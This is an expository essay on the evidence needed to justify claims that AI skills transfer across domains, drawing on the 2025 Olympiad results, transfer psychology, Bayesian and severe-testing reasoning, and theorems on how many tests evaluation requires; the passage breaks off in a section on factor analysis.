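# Evidence Standards for Claims That AI Capabilities Transfer Across Domains

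## What it means for a skill to carry over to another domain

A transfer claim is the conclusion that an AI system that does well at one kind of task, or has trained on it, will do well at another. Developers make such claims when they present a new model, and governments rely on them when they have to use a test score to judge something nobody can test directly. Psychologists have argued about the same inference in human learners since about 1900, on questions such as whether Latin trains the mind in general or whether chess lessons help children at school. An evidence standard for transfer claims specifies how much evidence, and what kind, should persuade someone that a skill carries over.

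### The Olympiad inference

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a well-known case. Each country sends six students who have not yet entered university to attempt six very hard problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). About 8% of contestants win gold.

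In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental language model had reached that standard. According to his thread, reproduced on the forum page *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the score. The model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools, no internet, and proofs written in ordinary prose (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, and nobody outside the company had confirmed it at the time (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*).

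The test consisted of six problems from one contest, but people drew much broader conclusions from it. Wei wrote of arguments "at the level of human mathematicians", and a journalist at Scientific American equated the skills involved with those that artificial general intelligence would need, "human-level understanding and reasoning".

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two conclusions someone might draw from an AI system's success on Olympiad problems. The first is that the system can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and the second is that it has reached a human expert's level of mathematical reasoning. The paper finds the first reasonable and the second a much longer leap, because human reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and contest problems reveal little about these.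 In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), four of the same researchers call such overgeneralisations common.

Even the conclusion about textbook linear algebra has weaker support than claimed. The stated justification is that Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra, but the contest is for school students, and linear algebra is not one of its four fields. A language model that can write Olympiad proofs very probably can do textbook linear algebra, but the likelier reason is that it was trained on the textbooks. The inference to expert-level ability is also weak, though its conclusion could still be true, since a system could have all the qualities that the contest's six proof problems don't test.

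Wei also stressed that the result came from general-purpose reinforcement learning and not from a "narrow, task-specific methodology". But a general training method can produce a narrow skill. The same procedure could train one model on proofs and another on chess, and neither would necessarily be good at the other's task. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes a part of the thread in which Wei ranks four tests by how long their problems take the best humans, from about 0.1 minutes for a set of school word problems to about 100 minutes for the Olympiad. The problems do get harder, but all four tests are in mathematics, so the ranking isn't evidence that the skill carries over to another domain.

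### Domains and the distance between them

A domain is a family of tasks that share a subject, a format or a setting. Olympiad problems and textbook exercises belong to the same domain if tasks are grouped by subject, but to different domains if they are grouped by format, when the problems require proofs of several pages and the exercises require one-line answers. The source domain is where a system trained or showed its skill, and the target domain is where someone claims the skill carries over. A capability is what a system can do across a stated family of tasks under stated conditions. A score, such as 35 points out of 42, may be good or poor evidence of a capability.

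People, too, can raise a test score without gaining the broader capability it is taken to measure. Ericsson and colleagues (1980) had a college student practice remembering strings of digits for over a year, and his limit rose from about seven digits to seventy or more. When he was tested on letters, he could remember only about as many as he had digits at the start, as the National Academies recount in *How People Learn* (2000). His gains came from learning to group digits into familiar chunks, such as running times, rather than from a better memory, and letters can't be grouped into running times.

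Near transfer is transfer to tasks much like the source tasks, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with them on the surface. The difference is one of degree. In *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, applying plant biochemistry to biodiversity counts as fairly near, and applying it to climate policy as far by comparison. But whether two tasks belong to the same subject is a poor guide to the distance between them. The same review describes an experiment by Butler (2010) in which students applied what they had learned about bat wings to a new aeroplane design. In an experiment by Wooldridge and colleagues (2014), students failed to transfer one idea about evolution to another from the same section of a textbook chapter. Shared vocabulary can also mislead, because tasks described in the same terms may differ in structure. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems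 in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how human experts apply their usual reasoning to a neighbouring field because it uses their words and concepts, although causes work differently there.

In *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), the psychologists Barnett and Ceci argued that a century of research had not settled whether far transfer happens because researchers had been comparing unlike things, having not specified how source and target differed. They listed nine ways the two can differ, and concluded that it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer.

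Three of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions concern what carries over, and the other six describe the context. The learned skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The performance change may be a gain in speed, in accuracy or in the approach a learner takes. Memory demands depend on whether something prompts the learner to use the old skill or the learner has to think of it unaided. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarises Barnett and Ceci's view that transfer is most likely from a deep principle to a specific task, between tasks with similar requirements, and where memory demands are low.

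Suppose that a model is strong at competition mathematics, and someone claims that it will therefore be good at debugging a code repository, the collected files of a software project. Barnett and Ceci wrote about people, so some of the fit is loose, but the comparison comes out roughly like this:

| Dimension | Competition mathematics | Debugging a repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned skill | General proof strategies, such as looking for a quantity that never changes | Tracing a fault, partly by procedures specific to one language or library |
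| Performance change | More complete and correct proofs | More repairs that remove the fault and break nothing else |
| Memory demands | The solver knows that a proof technique is needed | Nothing signals that a proof technique would help |
| Knowledge domain | Number theory, geometry and so on | Software |
| Physical context | A problem statement and no tools | Files, a command line, programs to run |
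| Temporal context | One sitting of a few hours | Perhaps days, on code with a long history |
| Functional context | A contest | A product that people use |
| Social context | Solitary work | Other people's bug reports, conventions and reviews |
| Modality | Prose and formulas | Edits to code, error messages |

Knowledge domain, which is what most people mean by "another domain", is one of the nine rows. If the model fails at debugging, a difference in any of the other rows could be responsible. An evaluator can find out more by removing some of the differences, which could mean printing the faulty function on a single page, taking away the tools, and having the model argue in writing where the logic goes wrong. If the model succeeds on the page but fails in the repository, its logical skill has carried over and something else caused the failure, maybe searching the files or handling the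 tools.

The temporal row fits AI models worst. Barnett and Ceci meant the delay between learning something and using it, and a model whose parameters stay fixed does not forget during that delay.

A larger difficulty is that two domains may be nearer or farther apart for a model than for a person. A young Olympiad contestant may never have opened a code repository, whereas a language model has usually processed enormous amounts of public code before anyone trains it on contest problems. The blog post *Does "generalization" generalize?* makes the general point that how well a model handles a new request depends on how far the request is from its training data and how hard its developers optimised it for similar requests. By that measure, debugging might be close to the model's training data for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

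### How a model gets its skills, and what "transfer learning" means

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. Developers then commonly train it further in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked answers. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, it makes its own attempts, a program checks them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method suits tasks with easily checked answers, such as a number to compare with an answer key or code to run against tests. Wei presented Olympiad proofs as progress because they run to several pages and are hard to check that way.

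The base model is the model as it stood before the further training whose effect one wants to measure. (Many writers keep the term for a model that has had pretraining only. For measuring an effect, what matters is that the "before" model differs from the "after" model in nothing but the training under study.)

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The harness is the software that runs the test. It supplies the prompts and any tools, manages the model's memory and reads its answers, so changing it can change the score of an unchanged model. Contamination is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in the training data, which may let a model recall an answer instead of working it out. The 2025 Olympiad problems were new in July 2025, so exact recall is unlikely. But a model could still piece together an answer from similar questions and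 answers in its training data. Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, a term Melanie Mitchell takes up in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of her lecture at a 2025 machine-learning conference. A model that answers this way can still lack the broader ability the test is meant to measure.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "transfer" in their own sense, which causes confusion. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, researchers at first evaluated a model on held-out examples of the kind it had trained on. Once pretraining became the norm, they took large models trained on a collection such as ImageNet, a big set of labelled photographs, fine-tuned them for a new task and measured the results on that task. In practice, "transfer learning" came to mean reusing a trained model as a starting point and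 adjusting its parameters by training it on examples from the new task.

When a model with fixed parameters is given a new task, it can use only what it has already learned and what the prompt contains. A claim that such a model's skills transfer to reading X-rays therefore needs evidence that it can read them without further training. Good performance after fine-tuning on ten thousand X-rays shows only that the earlier training was a useful start, since the model may have learned to read X-rays during fine-tuning.

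### Four claims that people run together

"Mathematics carries over to debugging" can mean at least four things. In this section, A is the source domain and B is the target. Each version of the claim can fail in a different way, and a failed test counts against a version only to the extent that the failure would be unlikely if that version were true.

The claim that training on A improves B is a causal claim. An evaluator can test it by training one copy of a base model further on contest mathematics and another copy for just as long on something unrelated, then giving both the same debugging tasks. If they fix equally many bugs, that counts against the claim. If the mathematics-trained copy scores higher, part of the difference may be format gain, meaning that the training taught the model to write its answers where the scoring program looks for them, which raises the score without making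 any answer better.

A more modest, predictive claim is that models with high scores on A tend to have high scores on B, for whatever reason. An evaluator would have reason to doubt it if, in a new group of models, rankings on contest mathematics did not predict rankings on debugging. The predictive claim can easily be true when the causal one is false, because newer models are often trained on more of everything. Their scores in two domains can then rise together even if training in neither domain helps with the other.

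Research on chess shows how easily people mistake a predictor for a cause. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, note that chess masters are on average more intelligent than the general population, from which some researchers had inferred that chess lessons improve children's thinking. When Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments on chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, they found small to moderate gains in broader abilities. But better-designed studies showed smaller effects, and according to the British Psychological Society's *No "far transfer"*, the best-designed ones showed little or no far transfer. Skill at chess can still be a fair predictor of intelligence, perhaps because intelligent children are more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

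Developers often go beyond prediction and name an ability that supposedly explains both scores. After an advanced version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal level at a university programming contest, Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, cited that result and the model's Olympiad gold as a sign of "world class capabilities in abstract problem solving". This is an explanatory claim that performance in both domains draws on one ability. The claim would be weakened if further training greatly improved the model's proofs but not its programming, even though its programming had room to improve. Good results in both contests are consistent with the claim, but they are also consistent with two separate skills that were each practised extensively.

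A system may also succeed in several domains through a single ability that is not the one being claimed. Mitchell's lecture includes the story of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who, from 1904, was famous for doing arithmetic, telling the time, recognising playing cards and naming composers, all by tapping a hoof. A board of investigators pronounced his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had succeeded in four quite different domains by reading small changes of expression to know when to stop tapping. Testing him in more domains of the same sort would not have exposed this, because he would still have been able to see the questioner's face.

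A field claim is that success in tests carries over to practical work, and it is usually the claim that matters to an employer. The source and target may share a subject entirely and differ mainly in the physical, functional and social rows of the table. For example, a model might repair nearly every fault in a benchmark of isolated bugs, while a software team that uses it delivers working repairs no faster than a comparable team without it. That result would count against the field claim but would not invalidate the benchmark score. Mitchell writes that benchmark performance rarely predicts what a model can do in the real world. That generalisation covers many benchmarks and jobs, and it needs field evidence of its own.

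## How much evidence is needed in theory

Two careful evaluators can study the same debugging results and still disagree about whether training on contest mathematics produced them, if one started out more doubtful than the other. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a belief on new evidence, lets us calculate how many results it would take for them to agree.

### Prior belief and the strength of a result

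The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% belief is odds of 1, a 90% belief is odds of 9, and a 5% belief is odds of 1/19. In this form the theorem is:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The prior odds express how likely an evaluator thought a claim was before seeing a result, and the posterior odds express how likely the evaluator should think it is afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false.

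Suppose an evaluator wants to be 90% sure that further training on contest mathematics improves a model's debugging. An evaluator who starts at 50% needs evidence with a Bayes factor of 9. A sceptic who starts at 5% needs a factor of 171 to move from odds of 1:19 to 9:1. The sceptic may have good reasons for starting so low. For example, the best-designed studies of chess and music lessons found little or no far transfer in people, although language models may differ.

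Now the model trains on mathematics and its debugging score rises. Suppose the probability of a rise is 0.8 if transfer is real, since noise can hide a small effect, and 0.2 if it isn't, since format gain or contamination could also raise the score. The Bayes factor is then 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two independent results of this kind have a combined factor of 16, which is enough for the undecided evaluator. The sceptic needs four results, with a combined factor of 256, because three only reach 64.

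A better experiment would convince both evaluators with fewer results. The experimenters could also train a control copy on unrelated material with the same answer format, so that any gain from learning the format largely cancels out, and count only a clear lead over that copy as a success. If this control lowers the probability of a success without transfer from 0.2 to 0.02, the Bayes factor rises to 40. One such success is enough for the undecided evaluator, and two are enough for both.

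| Successes | Undecided, no control | Sceptic, no control | Undecided, with control | Sceptic, with control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 98% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 46% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3 | 98% | 77% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Making the test more sensitive would have helped far less. Even if it always detected a real effect, the factor would only rise from 4 to 5. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about scientific results in general. The probability of a success when the claim is true can't exceed 1, so most of the room for improvement lies in lowering the probability of a success when the claim is false. The paper's example is software that uses brain activity to reconstruct the image a person is looking at. A realistic picture is poor evidence that the software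 has read the brain, because an image generator produces realistic pictures anyway. With illustrative probabilities of 0.95 if the software has read the brain and 0.90 if it hasn't, the factor is about 1.06. If the output instead has to identify the true image among 100 candidates, and does so with probability 0.9 when the reconstruction is genuine and 0.01 when it isn't, the factor is 90.

Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a test with strict controls can miss a real but small effect. In the debugging example, a control that also halved the 0.8 would leave a factor of 20, still much better than 4.

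Failures count too. Without the control, a failure has probability 0.2 if transfer is real and 0.8 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds that transfer is real by 1/4 and exactly cancels one success.

All of this depends on numbers that somebody has to estimate, and the 0.2 is the hard one. "No transfer" isn't a single situation. It includes a contaminated benchmark, a change in answer format, a lucky run and whatever else nobody has thought of, and each would produce a higher score with a different probability. An evaluator has to name the main rivals and, ideally, measure how often they produce a success on their own. (Real evaluators also tend not to update as neatly as the theorem prescribes.)

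### Results that share a flaw

Bayes factors can be multiplied only if the results are independent, both when the claim is true and when it is false. Suppose a success has probability 0.8 with transfer and 0.2 without it, and four laboratories each report a success on the same debugging benchmark. Suppose also that the 0.2 is entirely the chance that the benchmark's answers leaked into the training data. A leak would give all four laboratories a misleading success, so the probability of four successes without transfer is still 0.2, whereas independent tests would make it 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. The probability of four successes with transfer is at most 0.8, so the four reports together have a Bayes factor of at most 4, no more than one report alone.

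A shared base model causes the same problem. If its pretraining included so much code that almost any further training brings out a debugging skill it already had, four experiments on that model would all show better debugging after mathematics training. All four would wrongly suggest that the mathematical content caused the improvement.

Most real cases lie somewhere between complete independence and complete overlap. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for a simple model in which n results measure the same signal and every pair of them has correlation ρ. The results are worth only

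n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred results are worth about nine and a thousand are worth about ten. At 0.5, four are worth 1.6 and no number of them is worth more than two. The formula assumes continuous measurements, so it applies only loosely to successes and failures, but in the debugging example four results with a correlation of 0.5 would have a combined factor of about 9 where independent ones have 256. That barely satisfies the undecided evaluator. The sceptic would never get past 46%, however many more such results came in, and would do better to ask for one experiment with another base model and another benchmark.

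Selective reporting can mislead even more. Suppose a developer runs ten independent debugging tests without a control and announces only that one of them showed improvement. An evaluator who takes it for the only test would use a factor of 4. If the evaluator knows that there were ten tests and that at least one showed improvement, the factor is only about 1.1, because the probability of that result is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if transfer is not real and almost 1 if it is. If the evaluator also learns that the other nine tests failed, the factor becomes 4 × (1/4)⁹, or 1/65,536, which is overwhelming evidence against the claim.

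### The cost of being wrong

The 90% in the example was arbitrary. How sure someone needs to be depends on what they will do with the conclusion and what it costs to be wrong. Let p be the probability that a transfer claim is true. Acting on the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of false acceptance, meaning the harm done by relying on a claim that is false. Ignoring it has an expected cost of p times the cost of false rejection. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

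p > c(false acceptance) / [c(false acceptance) + c(false rejection)]

The threshold follows from a more general rule for choosing between two acts, which the philosopher Jeffrey (1956) gives in a footnote to *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. In one of his examples, a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. The skater should go if a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, but should stay on the bank if the soaking would be more than four times as bad as the skating would be good.

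Suppose someone claims that a model's skill at repairing programs carries over to breaking into computer networks. If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on the claim is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. Precautionary thresholds in safety frameworks rest on this reasoning. Now suppose a hospital wants to use a model in patient care because it answers medical exam questions well. If wrongly relying on the model is 20 times as bad as wrongly doing without it, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

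How much evidence someone needs depends on their prior and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A sceptic with a 5% prior needs a Bayes factor of 380 to reach the hospital's threshold. The same prior is already just above the threshold for guarding against the danger, so the sceptic should take precautions before seeing any results, and anyone who wants to lift them needs evidence. A single failure in a test as sensitive as the one in the debugging example would lower the probability from 5% to about 1.3%, which is below that threshold.

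The philosopher Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists have to make ethical judgements in order to decide what is true. He reasoned that no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

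Jeffrey replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them, and let other people decide what to do with those probabilities. Evidence that a vaccine contains no live polio virus might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis has to pick one threshold of evidence for every use.

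Rudner had anticipated an objection of this kind. He wrote that stating a probability of 0.7 amounts to accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which itself requires a value judgement. This isn't logically convincing, since a person can be 70% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about that confidence. His argument is stronger in practice, because someone who puts the chance of a misleading success at 0.2 has had to decide which rival explanations to investigate and when to stop looking, and those decisions can reasonably depend on what is at stake. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's argument had faults but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

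Jeffrey's advice fits capability reports well, because the same report may go to a hospital, a software company and a security agency, each with its own evidence threshold. A report that gives a Bayes factor, or at least the probabilities behind it, is useful to all three. An evaluator who writes "transfer confirmed" has chosen a threshold for them. The values behind that choice need not be ethical ones. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, points out that the "values" in this debate include ideologies and material interests, and a company selling a model has a material interest.

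### Severe tests

Everything so far requires a prior, and many statisticians would say that the evaluator is often not justified in assigning one. Jeffrey describes an early alternative by the statistician Abraham Wald, which is to choose the rule whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This approach needs no prior, but Jeffrey calls it a counsel of extreme pessimism.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2024) proposes a different standard, under which we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were flawed. She calls this probability the test's severity. In the debugging example, the experiment without a control would expose a false claim with probability 0.8, and adding the control raises this to 0.98. If the developer runs ten uncontrolled tests and reports only the best result, a false claim is exposed only if all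 ten tests expose it, so the severity falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, Mayo (2025) warns that data dredging and cherry-picking raise the probability of error in this way.

In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) treats finding highly probable claims and finding well-tested ones as different goals. After one controlled success, the debugging claim has passed a severe test, but the sceptic gives it only a 68% chance of being true. A claim can also be highly probable but poorly tested. A language model that writes Olympiad proofs can very probably do textbook linear algebra, but the Olympiad barely tested this.

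Severity isn't enough for deciding whether to act on a transfer claim, because the cost threshold applies to a probability and severity doesn't supply one. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* also shows that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for passing changes with the sample size. But severity is very useful for judging an experiment. It makes us ask what would have happened if the claim were false, and two people with very different priors can agree on the answer. It often leads to the same advice as Bayes factors, which is to add controls and report every test.

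### Goodman's riddle

The example so far relies on the assumption that a set of debugging tasks measures "debugging", but any such set is finite, and the claim also covers tasks that nobody has tested.

Nelson Goodman described the difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, every emerald examined before a certain date is green. He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before that date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before the date is therefore both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

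Transfer claims have grue-like rivals, some of them realistic. Suppose a model fixes 90% of the bugs in a large benchmark. One hypothesis is that it fixes 90% of bugs in general. Another is that it fixes 90% of bugs in small, popular projects like those in the benchmark, and hardly any elsewhere. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every benchmark result, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and ten thousand more items from the same source would leave their odds unchanged. Testing the model on large, obscure projects would help distinguish them, but there would still be rivals that predict failure on some other, untested kind of project.

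Goodman argued that we prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it far more often in predictions that turned out well. Entrenchment is less reassuring for AI, because words like "debugging" and "reasoning" became entrenched through predictions about people, and a person who can find a fault in one program can usually find faults in others. We need evidence about models to show that the same words pick out groups of tasks on which models succeed or fail together.

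Statisticians avoid the riddle by limiting their conclusions to new items from the same distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists three conditions that are enough to justify inferring a model's average error on such items from its error on a benchmark. The benchmark items must be independent of the model, which contamination violates. They must also be independent random draws from that distribution, and there must be enough of them. The paper notes that weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice. To conclude anything about a different set of tasks, an evaluator needs additional assumptions and evidence for them, and these assumptions are most of what is in dispute in a transfer claim.

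### A bound on error in the target domain

One well-known theorem spells out assumptions that would be sufficient. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that learns in one domain and then has to work in another. Their example is a spam filter that learns from many users' email and then goes to a new user. They treat a domain as a distribution of inputs together with a rule giving the correct labels. Their bound on the error in the target domain, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is:

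ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂_HΔH(U_S, U_T) + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

Here h is the classifier, and ε_T(h) is its error in the target domain, which the evaluator wants to know. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error in the source domain. For the spam filter, this is how often it misclassifies the original users' email.

The next term measures how much the two domains differ with respect to the classifiers the learning method could have produced. Call this class H. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the divergence d̂_HΔH is twice the largest difference in disagreement rate between the samples U_S and U_T for any such pair. Estimating it requires no labels, so one doesn't need to know which of the new user's messages are spam. To estimate a closely related divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish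 source examples from target examples. If it does little better than guessing, the domains are similar with respect to that class of classifiers.

The square-root term accounts for having only m′ unlabelled examples from each domain. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Finally, λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can achieve across both domains. If the new user treats newsletters as spam and everyone else wants to read them, no filter can be right for both, and λ is large. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that when λ is large, we cannot expect to learn a good target classifier from source data alone. Unlike the divergence, λ depends on the correct labels in the target domain, so an evaluator without those labels has to assume that λ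 is small.

This bound is a useful list of ways transfer can fail, but it is unlikely to give useful numbers for a language model. The square-root term alone can make it useless. For a very simple class with a VC dimension of 10, at 95% confidence, ten thousand examples from each domain give a term of about 0.57, so the bound can't rule out an error rate of 57%. Reducing the term to 0.05 takes about two million examples from each domain, and large neural networks are far more flexible than this class.

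Flexibility also affects the other terms in opposite ways. A richer class is more likely to contain something that does well in both domains, which makes λ smaller, but it is also better at telling the domains apart, which makes the divergence larger. Almost any reasonable classifier can distinguish Olympiad problems from bug reports, so the divergence term would be close to its maximum of 1, and the bound would say that the error in debugging is at most about 100%. That is true, but it is no reason to expect the model to fail. (The theorem also concerns classifiers that choose between two labels, so applying it to long proofs and code repairs is at best an analogy.)

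### How many tests for how many domains

An evaluator can avoid assuming anything about transfer by testing the target domain directly. This requires little data for a single domain. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at most about 385 independent items (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384), however complicated the model is.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study how many queries an evaluator needs to determine a capability over a whole family of tasks. They prove that for m unrelated domains and an error margin of ε, the number can be as large as m/ε², up to a constant factor.

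The proof uses a model whose failure rate in each domain is either slightly above or slightly below one half, decided by a separate coin toss for each domain, so results in one domain reveal nothing about any other. If the evaluator has n queries in total, at least one of the m domains gets no more than n/m of them on average, and it takes about 1/ε² queries to tell the two failure rates apart. Choosing the queries adaptively doesn't remove this requirement, and neither does asking only for the model's worst domain, because any of them could be the worst.

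So ten unrelated domains need about 3,850 items. That gives each estimate 95% confidence separately, but if their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are within the margin is about 60%. For 95% confidence in all ten at once, a standard correction requires about 788 items per domain, or nearly 7,900 in total.

When domains overlap, the evaluator can get by with far fewer, because one item can count towards several domains. Suppose that the evaluator draws all the items from a single mixture q. Items that are common in domain pᵢ but rare in q then have to count for more in the estimate for that domain, and the more uneven these weights are, the noisier the estimate. The χ²-divergence measures the unevenness:

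χ²(pᵢ‖q) = ∫ (dpᵢ/dq − 1)² dq

It is zero when the domain and the mixture are identical. The χ²-radius of a family of domains P is the divergence of the worst-served domain when the evaluator has chosen the best possible mixture:

V(P) = inf_q max_i χ²(pᵢ‖q)

Wu and colleagues show that an evaluator can then estimate the success rate in every domain, with probability at least 1 − δ, using on the order of (1 + V(P)) log(m/δ)/ε² items.

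If the m domains have no items in common, the best mixture draws equally from each, and 1 + V(P) equals m, so the mixture does not reduce the number of draws needed. If all the domains are the same, V(P) is zero. In one of their proofs, Wu and colleagues use a pool of items of which each domain contains a different half. Drawing evenly from the whole pool gives weights of 0 or 2, so V(P) is at most 1 however many domains there are. About 770 draws then give each of ten domains roughly 385 relevant items, whereas ten domains with no items in common would need 3,850 draws. As m increases, the total grows only logarithmically, and Wu and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable.

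Here, "overlap" means that domains contain the same items, not that they require the same skill. Olympiad problems and bug reports have no items in common, so they don't overlap, even if one ability explains a model's success at both. The reduction in evidence needed comes entirely from testing several target domains at once, not from inferring the results in one domain from those in another.

### Claims without exceptions

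Some capability claims are about every case rather than the average. "This model can add" seems to mean that it adds any two numbers correctly, at least up to some length, and "this model never reveals a password" certainly allows no exceptions. Wu and colleagues prove that testing can't establish such claims without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem concerns functions that small Boolean circuits can compute. Each function takes n bits as input and either succeeds or fails on each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. An evaluator may test up to T inputs and must estimate the total number of failures to within M. If T × (2M + 1) is at most 2ⁿ⁻², no method can achieve this accuracy with probability at least 2/3 for every such function.

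The proof uses a coin toss to choose between a perfect model and one that fails only on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random. The evaluator's T queries would miss the block with probability at least 3/4. The two models then give identical results, and since their true numbers of failures are 0 and 2M + 1, no single estimate is within M of both. The estimate is then wrong half the time, so the evaluator fails with probability at least 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 allowed. A very small circuit can fail in this way, because it only has to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers.

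For example, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of 32-bit numbers to add. By the same argument, even two trillion tests would probably not distinguish a perfect adder from one that fails on a block of two million pairs. But the faulty adder is wrong on only about one pair in nine trillion. A few hundred tests are enough to estimate how often it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, since 300 correct answers in a row support an error rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. The theorem matters most when a few failures could do great harm, or when someone might be deliberately looking for them.

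The result also depends on which models are possible. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, ten random tests will miss a wrong one only about once in a thousand times. Ten tests are enough even though there are as many inputs as before, because a wrong parity function's mistakes can't be confined to a few inputs.

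Where real language models lie between these extremes is an empirical question. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results to hold for neural networks, but they haven't proved any. Their theorems are about the worst model in a class, so even a similar proof for neural networks would not show that training tends to produce such models. Evaluators may also be able to examine a model's training data or internal workings as well as its answers.

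The proof of the m/ε² result assumes a model whose results in different domains are unrelated, so it is not evidence that skills do not transfer. Whether real models are like this is the question in dispute. If their results are related, a score in one domain can replace some of the testing in another. Suppose that earlier models' mathematics scores predicted their debugging scores with a typical error of 5 percentage points, and that the new model is similar enough for the pattern to hold. The prediction could then replace about 100 of the 385 debugging items.

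## Correlations between scores in different domains

Language models that score higher than others on contest mathematics usually score higher on programming and science questions too. Every public leaderboard adds examples of this pattern, so it is the most plentiful evidence for transfer claims. It supports predictive claims quite well but causal claims hardly at all, because of how analysts infer ability from scores.

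### From a table of scores to a general factor

The table has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some columns hold percentages and others hold ratings, so the analyst first rescales each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation r between two columns is 1 if their scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variance in one column that can be predicted from the other with a straight line, so a correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variance.

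Twelve benchmarks have 66 pairwise correlations, which is too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis condenses them by finding the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This is the first component. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of what is left, and so on. Each component's variance is its eigenvalue, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, K. If every pair of benchmarks had the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the total variance would be:

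share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for 81% of the variance. A first component with 80% of the variance therefore reflects the same fact as the high correlations and isn't a separate finding.

Factor analysis goes further and assumes that something unobserved lies behind the scores. In the simplest version, the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j is:

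z_ij = λ_j g_i + u_ij

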